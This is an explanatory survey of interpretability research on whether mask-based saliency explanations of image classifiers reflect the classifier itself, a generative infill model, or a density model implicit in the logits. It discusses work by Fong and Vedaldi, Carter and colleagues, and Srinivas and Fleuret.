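# Whether mask-based explanations of image classifiers reflect the classifier or a generative model

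## What these explanations are and what the question means

Mask-based explanations aim to show which part of a picture mattered to an image classifier, a program that scores a picture for each class on a fixed list, such as "robin" or "goose". These methods hide part of the picture, run the classifier on the result and compare the new score with the old one. A search repeats this until it finds a small region that decides the outcome. Many later methods build on the search proposed in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2017). Researchers can use such regions to check whether a classifier relies on the object in the picture or on something that tends to appear beside it. This check assumes that the region reflects the classifier, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

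Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a robin on a branch a probability of 0.84 for the class "robin". A search returns a mask that keeps the bird's head sharp and blurs the body, the branch and the sky, and the probability stays near 0.84. This shows that one composite picture, with a sharp head and everything else blurred, gets a high score for "robin", and that the search found no smaller sharp region that does as well. It does not establish the broader claim that the classifier recognises robins by their heads. The classifier's training images probably contained nothing like this composite. If a second neural network painted a realistic body and branch into the hidden area instead, the composite would look like a photograph, but the classifier would be responding partly to what that network painted. The mask's selection of the head could therefore reflect how the classifier decides,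 how the second network paints, or a distribution over images that one can read into the classifier's raw scores.

### Logits, probabilities and log-odds

For every class, the classifier computes a raw score called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits of all classes into class probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Writing $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on image $x$,

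$$p(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}.$$

Suppose there are only three classes, and the robin photograph gets logits of 4 for "robin", 2 for "sparrow" and 1 for "finch". The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7. Dividing each by their sum, 64.7, gives probabilities of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The log-odds of a class is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the combined probability of the other classes. For "robin" that is the logarithm of 0.84/0.16, or about 1.7.

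Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities. If a mask lowers all three logits by 3, to 1, −1 and −2, it has a large effect on the logit for "robin", which falls from 4 to 1, but no effect on the probability, which is still 0.84, or the log-odds, which are still 1.7.

Published methods differ in which form of the classifier's output they use. Fong and Vedaldi's search lowers the softmax probability of the class. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use the logit, which is the score before softmax. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use log-odds. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) treats the probabilities as the intended output and the logits as a step toward them, because training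 usually applies softmax before comparing the network's output with the correct label.

### Masks and infill

A mask is a map with one value per pixel that determines whether the pixel is kept or removed. In Fong and Vedaldi's version, the value lies between 0 and 1, where 1 keeps the pixel, 0 removes it, and anything in between mixes the pixel with its replacement. For example, a pixel of brightness 200 with a mask value of 0.25 and a grey replacement of brightness 120 ends up at 140. "Attribution map" is a broader term for any map that gives each pixel a degree of importance for the classifier's output, whether or not a search over masks produced it, and an optimised mask often serves as one.

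A classifier accepts only complete images, so a removed pixel must be replaced. The replacement is called the infill. Heuristic infill follows a fixed rule. Fong and Vedaldi consider a constant colour, random noise and blur. They call these proxies because they would ideally simulate a natural change to the scene, but have no access to the process that produced the image. Generative infill comes from a trained model that predicts the missing pixels from the remaining ones.

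The search can have either of two objectives. The deletion objective is to find the smallest region whose removal lowers the class score. The preservation objective is to find the smallest region that keeps the score high when everything else is removed. (Chang and colleagues call these the "smallest deletion region" and the "smallest supporting region".) The robin mask above came from the preservation objective. The two objectives can select different regions. If the head alone is enough for "robin", and the red breast alone is also enough, then a preservation search can stop at the head, while a deletion search has to remove both before the score drops. Saying that "the mask picked out the head" is therefore a claim about sufficient evidence if the mask came from preservation, and about indispensable evidence if it came from deletion.

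Whichever way the search runs, it evaluates the classifier on altered images, and the dispute is largely about what kind of images these are. The data distribution is the probability distribution from which the classifier's training images were drawn. An off-distribution image is one unlike those the classifier was trained on. Fong and Vedaldi were already concerned about such images in 2017, because neural networks can return nonsensical outputs for odd inputs that rarely occur in normal use, and a search over masks can find those inputs.

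### Two things called "the generative model"

In the general sense, a generative model represents a probability distribution over images, while a classifier represents the probability of a class given an image. In the debate over masks, people use "generative model" for two different things, which are easy to confuse.

One of them is inside the classifier. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) observed that one can read the logits of an ordinary classifier as the logarithm of a density over images and classes, up to a constant, without altering the network. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, call the result the implicit density model. On this reading, a high "robin" logit means that the picture is probable for the class "robin". The classifier doesn't have to be trained for this purpose,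 and nothing guarantees that the implicit density resembles the density of real robin photographs.

The other is the infill model, the separate network that fills in the removed pixels. Chang and colleagues use Contextual Attention GAN. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (Agarwal and Nguyen, 2019) uses DeepFill-v1. Such a network has its own weights and training, and it outputs pixels rather than class scores. It also stays the same when one classifier is swapped for another, whereas the implicit density model changes with the classifier because it is built only from the classifier's logits.

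A method can involve an infill model, the implicit density model, both or neither. Fong and Vedaldi's method uses blur and scores the probability, so it involves neither. The 2019 method of Fong and colleagues also uses blur but scores the logit, so it involves only the implicit density model. Chang and colleagues' method uses an infill model but scores log-odds, which don't change when all the logits shift by the same amount.

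A "high-density region" is a part of image space to which a distribution assigns high probability, so the term is ambiguous unless we specify the distribution. An image may be probable under the implicit density model and very improbable under the data distribution. The infill model has a third distribution, which approximates the data distribution only as well as its training allowed.

### Two readings of "the classifier"

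The claim that masks describe the classifier depends on what "the classifier" means. It can mean a mathematical function, which is defined on every possible array of pixels, including static. Its response to a sharp head in an otherwise blurred image is then as much a fact about it as its response to an ordinary photograph. "The classifier" can also mean the classifier as it behaves on images like those in the data. In that case, two networks that agree on every real photograph but disagree on blurred composites are the same classifier for practical purposes, and any difference between their explanations that comes from the composites is irrelevant. Fong and Vedaldi lean towards this second reading when they say they aim to describe behaviour "under normal operating conditions", although a classifier's inputs don't normally contain blur, noise and grey patches.

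*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) examines a similar problem for Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. This method also requires deciding what a missing input means. One option is to fill in values for the missing input without regard to the known ones. An input that the model ignores then never gets credit, but the model runs on combinations that could not occur. The other option is to average over the values that usually accompany the known inputs. This keeps the combinations realistic, but inputs that the model does not use can get credit. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts mortality never receives body mass index, which still gets credit because it correlates with inputs that the model does receive.

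Chen and colleagues conclude that the right option depends on the purpose. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares about the data and very little about the model. They favour staying true to the model for most uses of explanation, in which the model is what needs explaining.

Filling in the masked part of an image involves the same choice, between a fill that ignores the surrounding pixels, such as a grey patch, and one that depends on them, such as a generative infill. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two ways of treating missing inputs agree only if the inputs are independent, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent. They conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. That is hard to dispute, but it doesn't mean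 that all assumptions are equally good for a given purpose.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the classifier's output depends on, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a human viewer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this distinction from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. The robin mask is plausible because people also tell birds apart by their heads. If the classifier relied on the branch, a mask over the branch would be more faithful, even though it would look like a failure of the method.

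An explanation can also look convincing and still be wrong about the model. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) cites Lipton's warning that researchers can tune explanations to satisfy people and so hide a model's flawed reasoning. For image classifiers, *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports that more plausible explanations did not imply less reliance on shortcuts, which are cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but are not the thing being classified. A mask that closely fits the object is therefore weak evidence that the mask is right about the classifier.

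Fong and Vedaldi define an explanation as a rule that predicts the classifier's response to certain inputs, and its faithfulness as how accurately it predicts. They note that measuring this accuracy requires a distribution over images, because accuracy is averaged over them. A rule can predict well on photographs and badly on composites, so its faithfulness depends on which of the two readings of "the classifier" is chosen.

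Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue more generally that faithfulness is not fully specified. Anyone who wants to measure it must choose which altered inputs to compare with the original, which responses count in the explanation's favour and how to combine the results. The measurement also depends on a score, such as a probability or a logit. Two common criteria are whether the selected part of the input is enough to support the output, and whether the output suffers when that part is removed. These correspond closely to the preservation and deletion objectives, respectively. Shanklin and colleagues show that the two criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, so one researcher can call a mask "faithful" and another, using a different criterion, can deny it without contradicting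 the first.

### Four views

Fong and Vedaldi, and later Fong and colleagues, hold that an optimised mask describes how the classifier's output depends on its input, if the search is limited to smooth, simple masks that do not exploit the network's quirks. Srinivas and Fleuret hold that a mask scored by a logit describes the implicit density model, not the classification decision. Chang and colleagues and Agarwal and Nguyen argue that heuristic infill tests the classifier on images outside its training distribution, and that learning what its decisions on ordinary images depend on requires realistic infill. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, object that an infill model can share the classifier's biases and restore the telltale detail that was masked. *Discriminative Feature Attributions* (2023) similarly notes that large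 generative models can themselves be biased and uninterpretable.

These views conflict less often than their wording suggests because they do not all concern the same methods. Srinivas and Fleuret's objection applies to the logit-scored masks of 2019 but not to the probability-scored masks of 2017. The concern about infill models does not apply to blur, though Wäldchen and colleagues are just as critical of infill that does not depend on the surrounding image, which they think can create shapes that were not in the picture. A method that scored logits and used generative infill would face both objections.

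## How the search selects a region, and the case that it describes the classifier

An older way to explain an image classifier is to compute the gradient of its output, which measures how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Fong and Vedaldi show that this can fail for a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The gradient is the list of weights, which is the same for every photograph, so it can't identify what mattered in a particular one. They conclude that the meaning of an explanation depends on which changes to the input it considers. To find out which part of a photograph a classifier uses, they delete parts of it.

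### The 2017 search

Fong and Vedaldi's search mainly uses the deletion objective. It looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + p(c \mid \Phi(x; m)),$$

where $x$ is the photograph, $\Phi(x; m)$ is the composite that results from applying the mask to it, and $p(c \mid \cdot)$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. The term $\lVert 1-m \rVert_1$ adds up how much the mask removes, and the number $\lambda_1$ sets the price of removal. If removal cost nothing, the search could simply remove the whole picture.

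Their general description allows any class score, but their implementation lowers the softmax probability given by GoogLeNet, a neural network for image classification. (When they tested how well masks locate objects, they lowered the probabilities of the five top classes together.)

The infill is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. Where the mask is 0, the blur has a standard deviation of ten pixels, and higher mask values give a weaker blur. Because the composite changes gradually with the mask, the search can use gradient descent. It calculates how the objective would change with each mask value, adjusts all the values slightly to lower the objective, and repeats this 300 times. It starts from a circle in the centre of the picture, just large enough that blurring it causes 99% of the drop in probability that blurring the whole picture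 would.

A search with no further restrictions tends to find masks that fool the classifier. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask adds fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it leaves a pole intact and puts sharp-edged shapes in the sky beside it. GoogLeNet no longer recognises either picture, although a person easily would. In a more extreme example from Dabkowski and Gal (2017), *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, a mask changes a photograph of a tabby cat almost imperceptibly, and the classifier no longer recognises the cat. These adversarial masks change the output by adding a misleading pattern, whereas the search is supposed to find masks that change it by removing evidence.

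Such masks are possible because a mask with one free value per pixel has 50,176 values for a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The search can in effect draw on the picture by slightly adjusting many of these values. Grey or noisy infill makes this easier than blur does, because it creates sharp contrasts with the remaining pixels.

Fong and Vedaldi restrict the search in three ways. They give the mask only 28 by 28 values, which they enlarge eightfold and blur, so that it cannot contain fine detail. They add a penalty for differences between neighbouring mask values, raised to the third power. Under this penalty, a drop from 1 to 0 between two neighbours costs 1, while the same drop in four equal steps costs 4 × 0.25³, or about 0.06, so the search prefers a few regions with soft edges to many small specks. Finally, they shift the mask relative to the photograph by a random distance of up to three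 pixels, which they call jitter, and minimise the average probability over these shifts. A fine pattern that works only in one exact position then loses its effect, but a blurred head is still blurred after a shift of three pixels. The full objective is

$$\lambda_1 \lVert 1-m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_u \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\big[p(c \mid \Phi(x(\cdot-\tau); m))\big],$$

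where $\nabla m(u)$ contains the differences between the mask value at point $u$ and its neighbours, $\beta$ is 3, and $\mathbb{E}_\tau$ is the average over the random shifts $\tau$.

Fong and Vedaldi then checked whether the masks also lower the probability in composites other than the one that the search produced. They blurred the masks further, cut them to on-or-off regions and applied them to 5,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with grey, noise and blur as infill. The probability fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. This is good evidence that most of these masks do not depend on a peculiarity of the blur or on fine detail in the mask. In a separate test, they drew the tightest box around the region that each method selected and blurred the box. Their masks needed smaller boxes on average than the other methods did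 to reduce the probability by 80%, 90%, 95% or 99%.

The masks also suggested hypotheses about the classifier. For a photograph of chocolate sauce, the mask removed a spoon, and blurring the spoon by hand lowered the probability of that class more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the ImageNet photographs of this class, and spoons seemed to be more common in them than jars. Other masks suggested that animals' faces mattered more than their feet. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 3,558 photographs, from 76 classes, in which annotators had marked eyes and feet. In every class, the masks removed the eyes more strongly than the feet on average. The difference was large for tigers and very small for bison.

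The masks did less well at locating whole objects. In the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of an attribution map falls on the object, they scored 37.5% on photographs from the COCO dataset. Always pointing at the centre scored 27.9%, and the best method scored 51.0%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected the masks to be competitive on this test, since the smallest region that matters may cover only part of an object or lie outside it.

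### Extremal perturbations

The 2017 objective adds together a probability, an area and a measure of smoothness. Fong and colleagues object that these quantities have no common unit, so nothing determines how much area a given drop in probability is worth. For example, one mask might remove 5% of a picture and leave a probability of 0.10, while another removes 8% and leaves 0.05. If area has a weight of 1, the totals are 0.15 and 0.13, and the search selects the larger mask because its total is lower. If the weight is 2, the totals are 0.20 and 0.21, and the search selects the smaller mask, even though the classifier is the same.

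Their solution is to fix the area in advance and let the search optimise only the score. For an area $a$, such as 10% of the picture, the search looks for

$$m_a = \arg\max_{m} f_c(\Phi(x;m)) \quad \text{subject to } m \text{ having area } a \text{ and being smooth},$$

where $f_c$ is the logit of the class, the score to which Srinivas and Fleuret object. This is the preservation objective, again with blur as the infill.

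Gradient descent needs mask values that can vary continuously, so it can't count the pixels that the mask keeps. Fong and colleagues instead sort the mask values from lowest to highest and compare them with the sorted values of a perfect mask of the right area. For a picture of ten pixels and an area of 20%, the perfect list is eight zeros followed by two ones. If the sorted values are five zeros and then 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences, 0.24. Sorting discards the positions of the pixels, so the penalty controls how much the mask keeps and pushes each value towards 0 or 1, but doesn't influence where the region lies. The penalty still has a weight, but Fong and colleagues make it so large that the mask meets the area limit almost exactly and the precise weight hardly matters.

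Smoothness no longer needs a penalty either, because the search can only build masks from smooth pieces. Each point of a coarse grid contributes a disc with a flat centre and soft edges, and each pixel of the full mask takes approximately the highest value among the discs that cover it. Taking the maximum keeps a value of 1 at 1, whereas ordinary blurring would average neighbouring values and turn much of the mask grey. Fong and colleagues prove that the resulting mask never changes faster from pixel to pixel than a disc does at its edge.

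The search runs separately for areas of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, then selects the smallest area at which the composite's logit is at least as high as the untouched photograph's. The result is an extremal perturbation. In a photograph of a porcupine, for example, keeping about 15% of the picture gives a higher logit than keeping all of it, and removing about 20% lowers the logit roughly as much as blurring everything does.

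An extremal mask supports a stronger claim than the 2017 mask. According to Fong and colleagues, it shows that no smaller mask would be enough, so one picture summarises a family of possible changes. This is true only among smooth masks, and only if gradient descent finds the best mask at each area, which is not guaranteed. The search also tries only six areas, so "smallest" is approximate. If 10% is too little and 20% is enough, the threshold could be anywhere in between.

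Most of the experiments use VGG16, another image classifier. In the pointing game on the PASCAL VOC dataset, extremal perturbations scored 88.0%, compared with 86.6% for Grad-CAM, a popular method that combines gradients with the activity of a late layer, and 69.6% for always pointing at the centre. Grad-CAM scored higher with another classifier, ResNet-50, by 90.4% to 88.9%, and on the COCO dataset with both classifiers. These results are respectable, but a plausible map can score well in the pointing game even if it is not faithful to the classifier.

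Fong and colleagues also tested whether larger masks always give higher scores, as one would expect if the classifier gradually accumulates evidence. Among areas below the smallest sufficient one, this held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs. This figure may overstate the support for the hypothesis. If the test used the same six areas, a photograph for which 10% is sufficient has only one smaller area, so it passes automatically because there is nothing to compare.

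### Later ways of finding masks

Searching for a mask takes hundreds of runs of the classifier for every photograph. Dabkowski and Gal instead train a second network that outputs a mask in a single step and can process more than a hundred photographs per second. They train it to produce small, smooth masks for which the class probability is high when only the selected region remains (the preservation objective) and low when that region is removed (the deletion objective).

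They were particularly concerned that any infill would add evidence of its own. A green patch, for instance, could suggest grass and so raise the probability of animals that often stand on grass. To stop the network from adapting to one infill, they chose it at random each time, using strong blur half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise. On ImageNet, their masks for GoogLeNet located objects with an error rate of 36.9%, compared with 43.1% for Fong and Vedaldi's search.

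A network that predicts masks is another trained model between the classifier and the explanation, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that it may have biases of its own. Their ImageNet version started from a ResNet-50 already trained to recognise objects, so a neat outline around a dog could partly reflect that training. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, they trained the mask network from scratch and still got recognisable objects. The pretrained network therefore can't be the only source of the outlines, but the mask network could still have learned typical object shapes from its own training.

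Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, provide evidence that the design of the mask network affects the masks. They kept the classifier, the objective and the penalties the same, and varied only which of the classifier's layers the mask network received as input. The average mask value was 84.0% with the earliest layer and 37.8% with the last two layers. The mask network with the earliest layer was also much worse at locating objects, so it may have failed at its task. But a user who saw only its masks would have concluded that the classifier needs most of the picture.

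Phang and colleagues also compared masks for one fixed classifier with masks that had to work for a changing pool of classifiers, which they kept training on masked images. The masks for the pool located objects better, with an error of 33.2%, compared with 36.1% for the fixed classifier's masks. But Phang and colleagues warn that masks for a pool show what any classifier might use, and may be inadequate for explaining a particular one. A mask can therefore match the object better but explain the classifier less well.

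In *Maximizing Invariant Data Perturbation with Stochastic Optimization*, Ikeno and Hara (2018) use the classifier's decision instead of a class score. They look for the widest range over which each pixel can vary while the top class stays the same, so only the order of the class scores matters. They treat pixels with a narrow range as important. On 200 animal photographs, turning the less important half of the pixels grey changed almost none of VGG16's decisions.

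Recent methods often don't use gradients. *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that divide the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (64 in its ImageNet experiments) and search over combinations of patches. Greedy search starts with the patch that scores highest alone, then repeatedly adds whichever remaining patch gives the highest combined score. This takes about 4,100 runs of the classifier and can miss patches that are useful only together.

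Gu and colleagues' method fixes the number of patches and draws many random masks of that size. It scores each mask by a response between 0 and 1, such as a class probability. It then keeps the highest-scoring masks, makes their patches more likely to be drawn in the next round, and repeats. The result is the best mask the search has tried, which may not be the best possible.

Gu and colleagues also apply the search to models that answer questions about pictures. For each wrong answer, they looked for a mask on the image that led the model to the right one. The search found such a mask for 255 of 270 wrong answers from Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 288 of 300 from LLaVA-v1.5-7B. IGOS++, a method that optimises masks with gradients, corrected about 70% for each model. The search favours masks that raise the probability of the desired answer, so these figures mainly show that such masks usually exist and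 that the search can find them. It is less clear that the hidden patches caused the mistakes.

### The case that a mask describes the classifier

The argument that the selected region describes the classifier starts with the search itself, which changes the picture, runs the classifier and records the output. Anyone with the same classifier can repeat the experiment with the final composite and get the same number. Fong and Vedaldi consider this the main advantage of their method over attribution maps that are harder to check. In a photograph of a truck, for example, a competing method had highlighted the back bumper. When they blurred the bumper, the probability of "truck" rose from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring the region their mask selected lowered it sharply. The bumper was therefore not the reason GoogLeNet classified the picture as a truck, at least when the alternative was a blurred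 bumper.

A defender of this view can also answer the complaint that the composites look strange by defining "the classifier" as a function on every possible image. If the infill is blur or grey, no other trained model is involved, so a given composite's score depends only on the classifier's weights. The strangeness may make the result less useful for predicting how the classifier handles photographs, but the result still describes the classifier.

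There is also direct evidence that masks depend on the classifier as well as on the picture. Fong and colleagues replaced VGG16's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and the masks changed markedly. If the method only outlined objects, the masks would have stayed the same. Phang and colleagues got the same result with their mask network.

Fong and Vedaldi's experiment with adversarial photographs is stronger evidence, because the pictures barely changed. They added faint noise that made the classifier give the wrong answer, then computed masks for the original and altered photographs. The masks differed enough that another network, using only the masks, classified photographs as original or altered with 93.6% accuracy. When they applied the masks to the altered photographs, the classifier's top answer was again its original one in 40.64% of 5,000 cases. Masks that reflected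 only what people can see in the photographs could not have produced these results.

Fong and colleagues also applied the same search inside a classifier, to a layer of GoogLeNet with 528 channels, each of which responds to a different learned feature. In one example, 25 of these channels were enough to keep the logit at its original level. This search switches off channels instead of blurring or painting over parts of the picture, so it doesn't need replacements for removed pixels. However, switching off 503 channels also puts the network in an unusual state.

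All of this supports the claim that a mask reflects a real response of the classifier. It is harder to establish that this response also explains the classifier's decision about the original photograph, because a region can be sufficient on its own even if the classifier relied on something else when it had the whole picture.

### When a few scattered pixels are enough

The view that the selected region describes the classifier is tested hardest when that region looks meaningless. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) looked for the fewest pixels that let a classifier keep its decision, without requiring them to form a smooth region. Their method starts from the full image and repeatedly removes the pixel whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least, replacing it with the dataset's average colour. The pixels that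 remain longest are those that keep the confidence high.

CIFAR-10 images have 1,024 pixels, and on average fewer than 5% of them, or about 50, were enough for a confidence of 99%. To a person, these pixels look like random specks. Four participants shown 5% of the pixels named the correct class 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and roughly 94% for people who see the whole image. The three classifiers were almost as accurate on these pixels as on full images. The table gives their accuracy in percent, first for networks trained on full images and then for new networks trained only on 5% of the pixels.

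| Network | Full pictures | Selected 5% | Random 5% | New network, selected 5% | New network, random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

The original networks were slightly more confident on the selected pixels than on the full pictures. They did no better than chance on random pixels, so their success on the selected ones was not due to a general tendency to classify sparse pictures confidently and correctly.

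Larger photographs gave similar results. Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, needed an average of 9.1% of the pixels to reach 90% confidence, and many of these pixels were near the borders. In a photograph of a pizza, they were mostly on the plate and the table. A new Inception v3 trained on only 10% of the pixels reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with about 77% for a network trained on full photographs.

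Carter and colleagues conclude that the specks are real patterns in the datasets, which classifiers learn because they help predict the label. They argue that a faithful explanation should therefore report the specks, and that a method designed to produce sensible-looking regions could mislead people into thinking the classifier works as intended.

The results for the new networks have another possible explanation, however. The original network had access to the full picture when it helped choose the pixels, so their positions can carry information about the class, and a new network could learn to predict the class from those positions. Carter and colleagues partly guard against this by selecting pixels for the class that the network predicted, not for the true class. But the prediction is correct more than 90% of the time, so the positions could still reveal most of the labels. This weakens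 the conclusion about the datasets. It does not affect the result for the original networks, which recognised the specks without having been trained on them.

The most informative result about what a mask describes comes from testing one network's selected pixels on other networks. One ResNet18 classified its own selected pixels with 94.8% accuracy. A second ResNet18, which differed only in its random starting weights, reached 25.8% on the same pixels, and networks of the other two designs did about as badly. If the pixels had shown what distinguishes a ship from a frog, the second network should have recognised them too. The pixels therefore describe the individual network much more than they describe ships and frogs.

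Carter and colleagues also found that a network needed more pixels to keep its decision when it had classified a picture correctly than when it had made a mistake. One would expect the opposite, because the networks were less confident when they were wrong, and a lower starting confidence should leave less room for removing pixels. This is only a correlation between the response to specks and performance on the full picture, but it is some evidence that the specks are relevant to normal use.

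The sufficient pixels are not unique, though. A faster version of the search selected a different sufficient set, mostly near the edges of the picture. For ResNet20, many of the selected pixels lay along the bottom border only because of how the search broke ties between equally good choices. Such results show that the selected pixels are enough, but not that they are the only ones that would be, or that the network used them when it had the whole picture.

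### Adversarial masks and the designer's choices

Critics of this view can point out that there are more than 10⁸⁰ ways to choose 51 pixels out of 1,024, so a search might find specks that happen to trigger the classifier, just as an unrestricted search finds the swirls on the cup. Carter and colleagues reply that adversarial examples add something to the picture, while their specks consist of unmodified pixels. This distinction is not entirely clear, because a speck surrounded by a uniform colour has sharp edges that the photograph did not contain, and the classifier may be responding partly to those edges.

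Fong and Vedaldi respond by restricting the search. A coarse, smooth, jittered mask can form far fewer misleading patterns, and fixing the area prevents the search from gaining a higher score by keeping more of the picture. Their masks still worked with infills that the search had never used, which suggests that the restrictions largely succeed. Dabkowski and Gal's random infill serves the same purpose. None of these measures guarantees success, and Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that adversarial patterns may still occur.

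If every response of the classifier is a true finding about it, then so are the swirls on the cup. Fong and Vedaldi accept this, and call such artefacts informative about part of the network's behaviour. They exclude them because they aim to describe normal operation, but then they must also justify using blurred composites. The only possible justification is that a smooth blur resembles a natural change more closely than fine swirls do. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about photographs, not a fact about the classifier.

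The restrictions also affect which region the search reports. Fong and Vedaldi found that their method did not produce clear masks for very small objects, and attributed this to the penalties on mask size and roughness. If a classifier relied on scattered pixels, a mask with 28 by 28 soft-edged values could not show it. The search would return the best smooth region, and the user could not tell from the picture that a better mask existed outside the permitted shapes. Dividing the photograph into 64 patches has the same effect.

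Phang and colleagues' experiments give an idea of how large such effects can be. They trained two mask networks for the same ResNet-50, one to make the classifier as uncertain as possible about the picture with the selected region removed, and the other to make the correct class as improbable as possible for that picture. Both networks also had to keep the class recognisable from the selected region. The average mask value was 35.5% with the first goal and 11.6% with the second. The goal and the size penalties, which Phang and colleagues tuned separately for each goal, may both have contributed to this difference, but the classifier did not, because it was the same in both cases.

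Extremal perturbations remove some of this freedom, since the user no longer has to choose how heavily to penalise area. Someone still has to choose the width of the discs, the strength of the blur and the score that counts as sufficient, although Fong and colleagues describe the optimisation as free of tunable settings. Halving the width of the discs would allow regions that the current search cannot produce, and some of these might be both smaller and sufficient.

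Disagreement of this kind is common among attribution methods. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the typical rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would be complete agreement). They argue that asking which explanation is correct usually makes little sense until each method's assumptions are explicit, and they propose a checklist for reporting them. For an optimised mask, the checklist would need to cover the objective, the score, the infill and the permitted sizes and shapes. Once these are reported, an extremal mask amounts to a precise claim about the classifier that other researchers can test. For example, the claim might be that no smooth region covering 10% of a photograph keeps the logit at its original level when everything else is blurred, and finding such a region would refute it.

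## The view that logit-based masks describe a density model inside the classifier

An extremal perturbation keeps the "robin" logit at its original level, whatever happens to the other classes' logits. Srinivas and Fleuret object that a single logit is uninformative about the classifier's decision, because it can be changed arbitrarily without changing any class probability. They argue that a mask selected using a single logit instead describes the density model implicit in the classifier.

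### Adding the same function to every logit

Let $g$ be any function that assigns a number to each image, and suppose someone adds $g(x)$ to all the logits of a classifier. The softmax function then gives

$$\frac{\exp(f_i(x)+g(x))}{\sum_j \exp(f_j(x)+g(x))} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\exp f_i(x)}{e^{g(x)}\sum_j \exp f_j(x)} = p(i \mid x).$$

The old and new classifiers give the same probabilities for every image, including blurred composites and static. They also have the same training loss, since the usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. But each logit has changed by $g(x)$, and its gradient by the gradient of $g$. A search that uses logits to score masks can therefore return different masks for two classifiers that make identical decisions.

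Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built such a $g$ into VGG19, a deeper relative of VGG16. They summed the activity of all channels at the top-left position of a late layer, multiplied the total by 10 and added the result to every logit. Grad-CAM maps computed from logits then highlighted the upper left corner of the picture for both "soccer ball" and "maze". Maps computed from probabilities did not change. Further training would not remove the addition, because the loss does not depend on it.

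Lerma and Lucas altered the network deliberately and illustrated the effect with a few pictures, so their example shows only that logit-based maps can go badly wrong. They did not test masks, but a search for extremal perturbations should have the same weakness. On the altered network, such a search could raise the logit by keeping whatever activates the top-left position, even if the object is elsewhere.

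### Reading logits as densities

The part of the logits that softmax discards has a use if one reads the classifier as an energy-based model. Such a model gives every input a number called its energy, and the density of an input is proportional to *e* raised to the power of minus its energy. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* takes the energy of an image and a class together to be the negative logit, which gives

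$$p(x, i) = \frac{\exp f_i(x)}{Z}, \qquad p(x) = \frac{\sum_j \exp f_j(x)}{Z},$$

where $Z$ is the total over all images and classes. Dividing the first expression by the second cancels $Z$ and gives the ordinary softmax probability. Taking logarithms splits the logit into three parts:

$$f_i(x) = \log p(i \mid x) + \log p(x) + \log Z.$$

The first part is the classifier's decision, the second is the implicit density of the image, and the third is the same for all images. Adding $g$ changes the implicit density but not the decision. Grathwohl and his co-authors, who proposed this reading, call the shift an "extra degree of freedom hidden within the logits" and use it to define the density.

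Srinivas and Fleuret work with the density of images within one class. If all $C$ classes are equally common, this is $p(x \mid i) = C\exp f_i(x)/Z$. For an original image $x$ and a masked image $x'$, the constants cancel:

$$\log \frac{p(x' \mid i)}{p(x \mid i)} = f_i(x') - f_i(x).$$

The assumption of equally common classes doesn't matter here, because a different class frequency would only change a constant that cancels as well.

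By this identity, the composite with the highest logit at each area, which Fong and colleagues search for, also has the highest implicit density for the class. The area they report is the smallest at which this composite's density is at least as high as the photograph's. In their porcupine example, 15% of the picture gives a higher logit than all of it, so the implicit density model assigns a higher porcupine density to a mostly blurred picture than to the original photograph.

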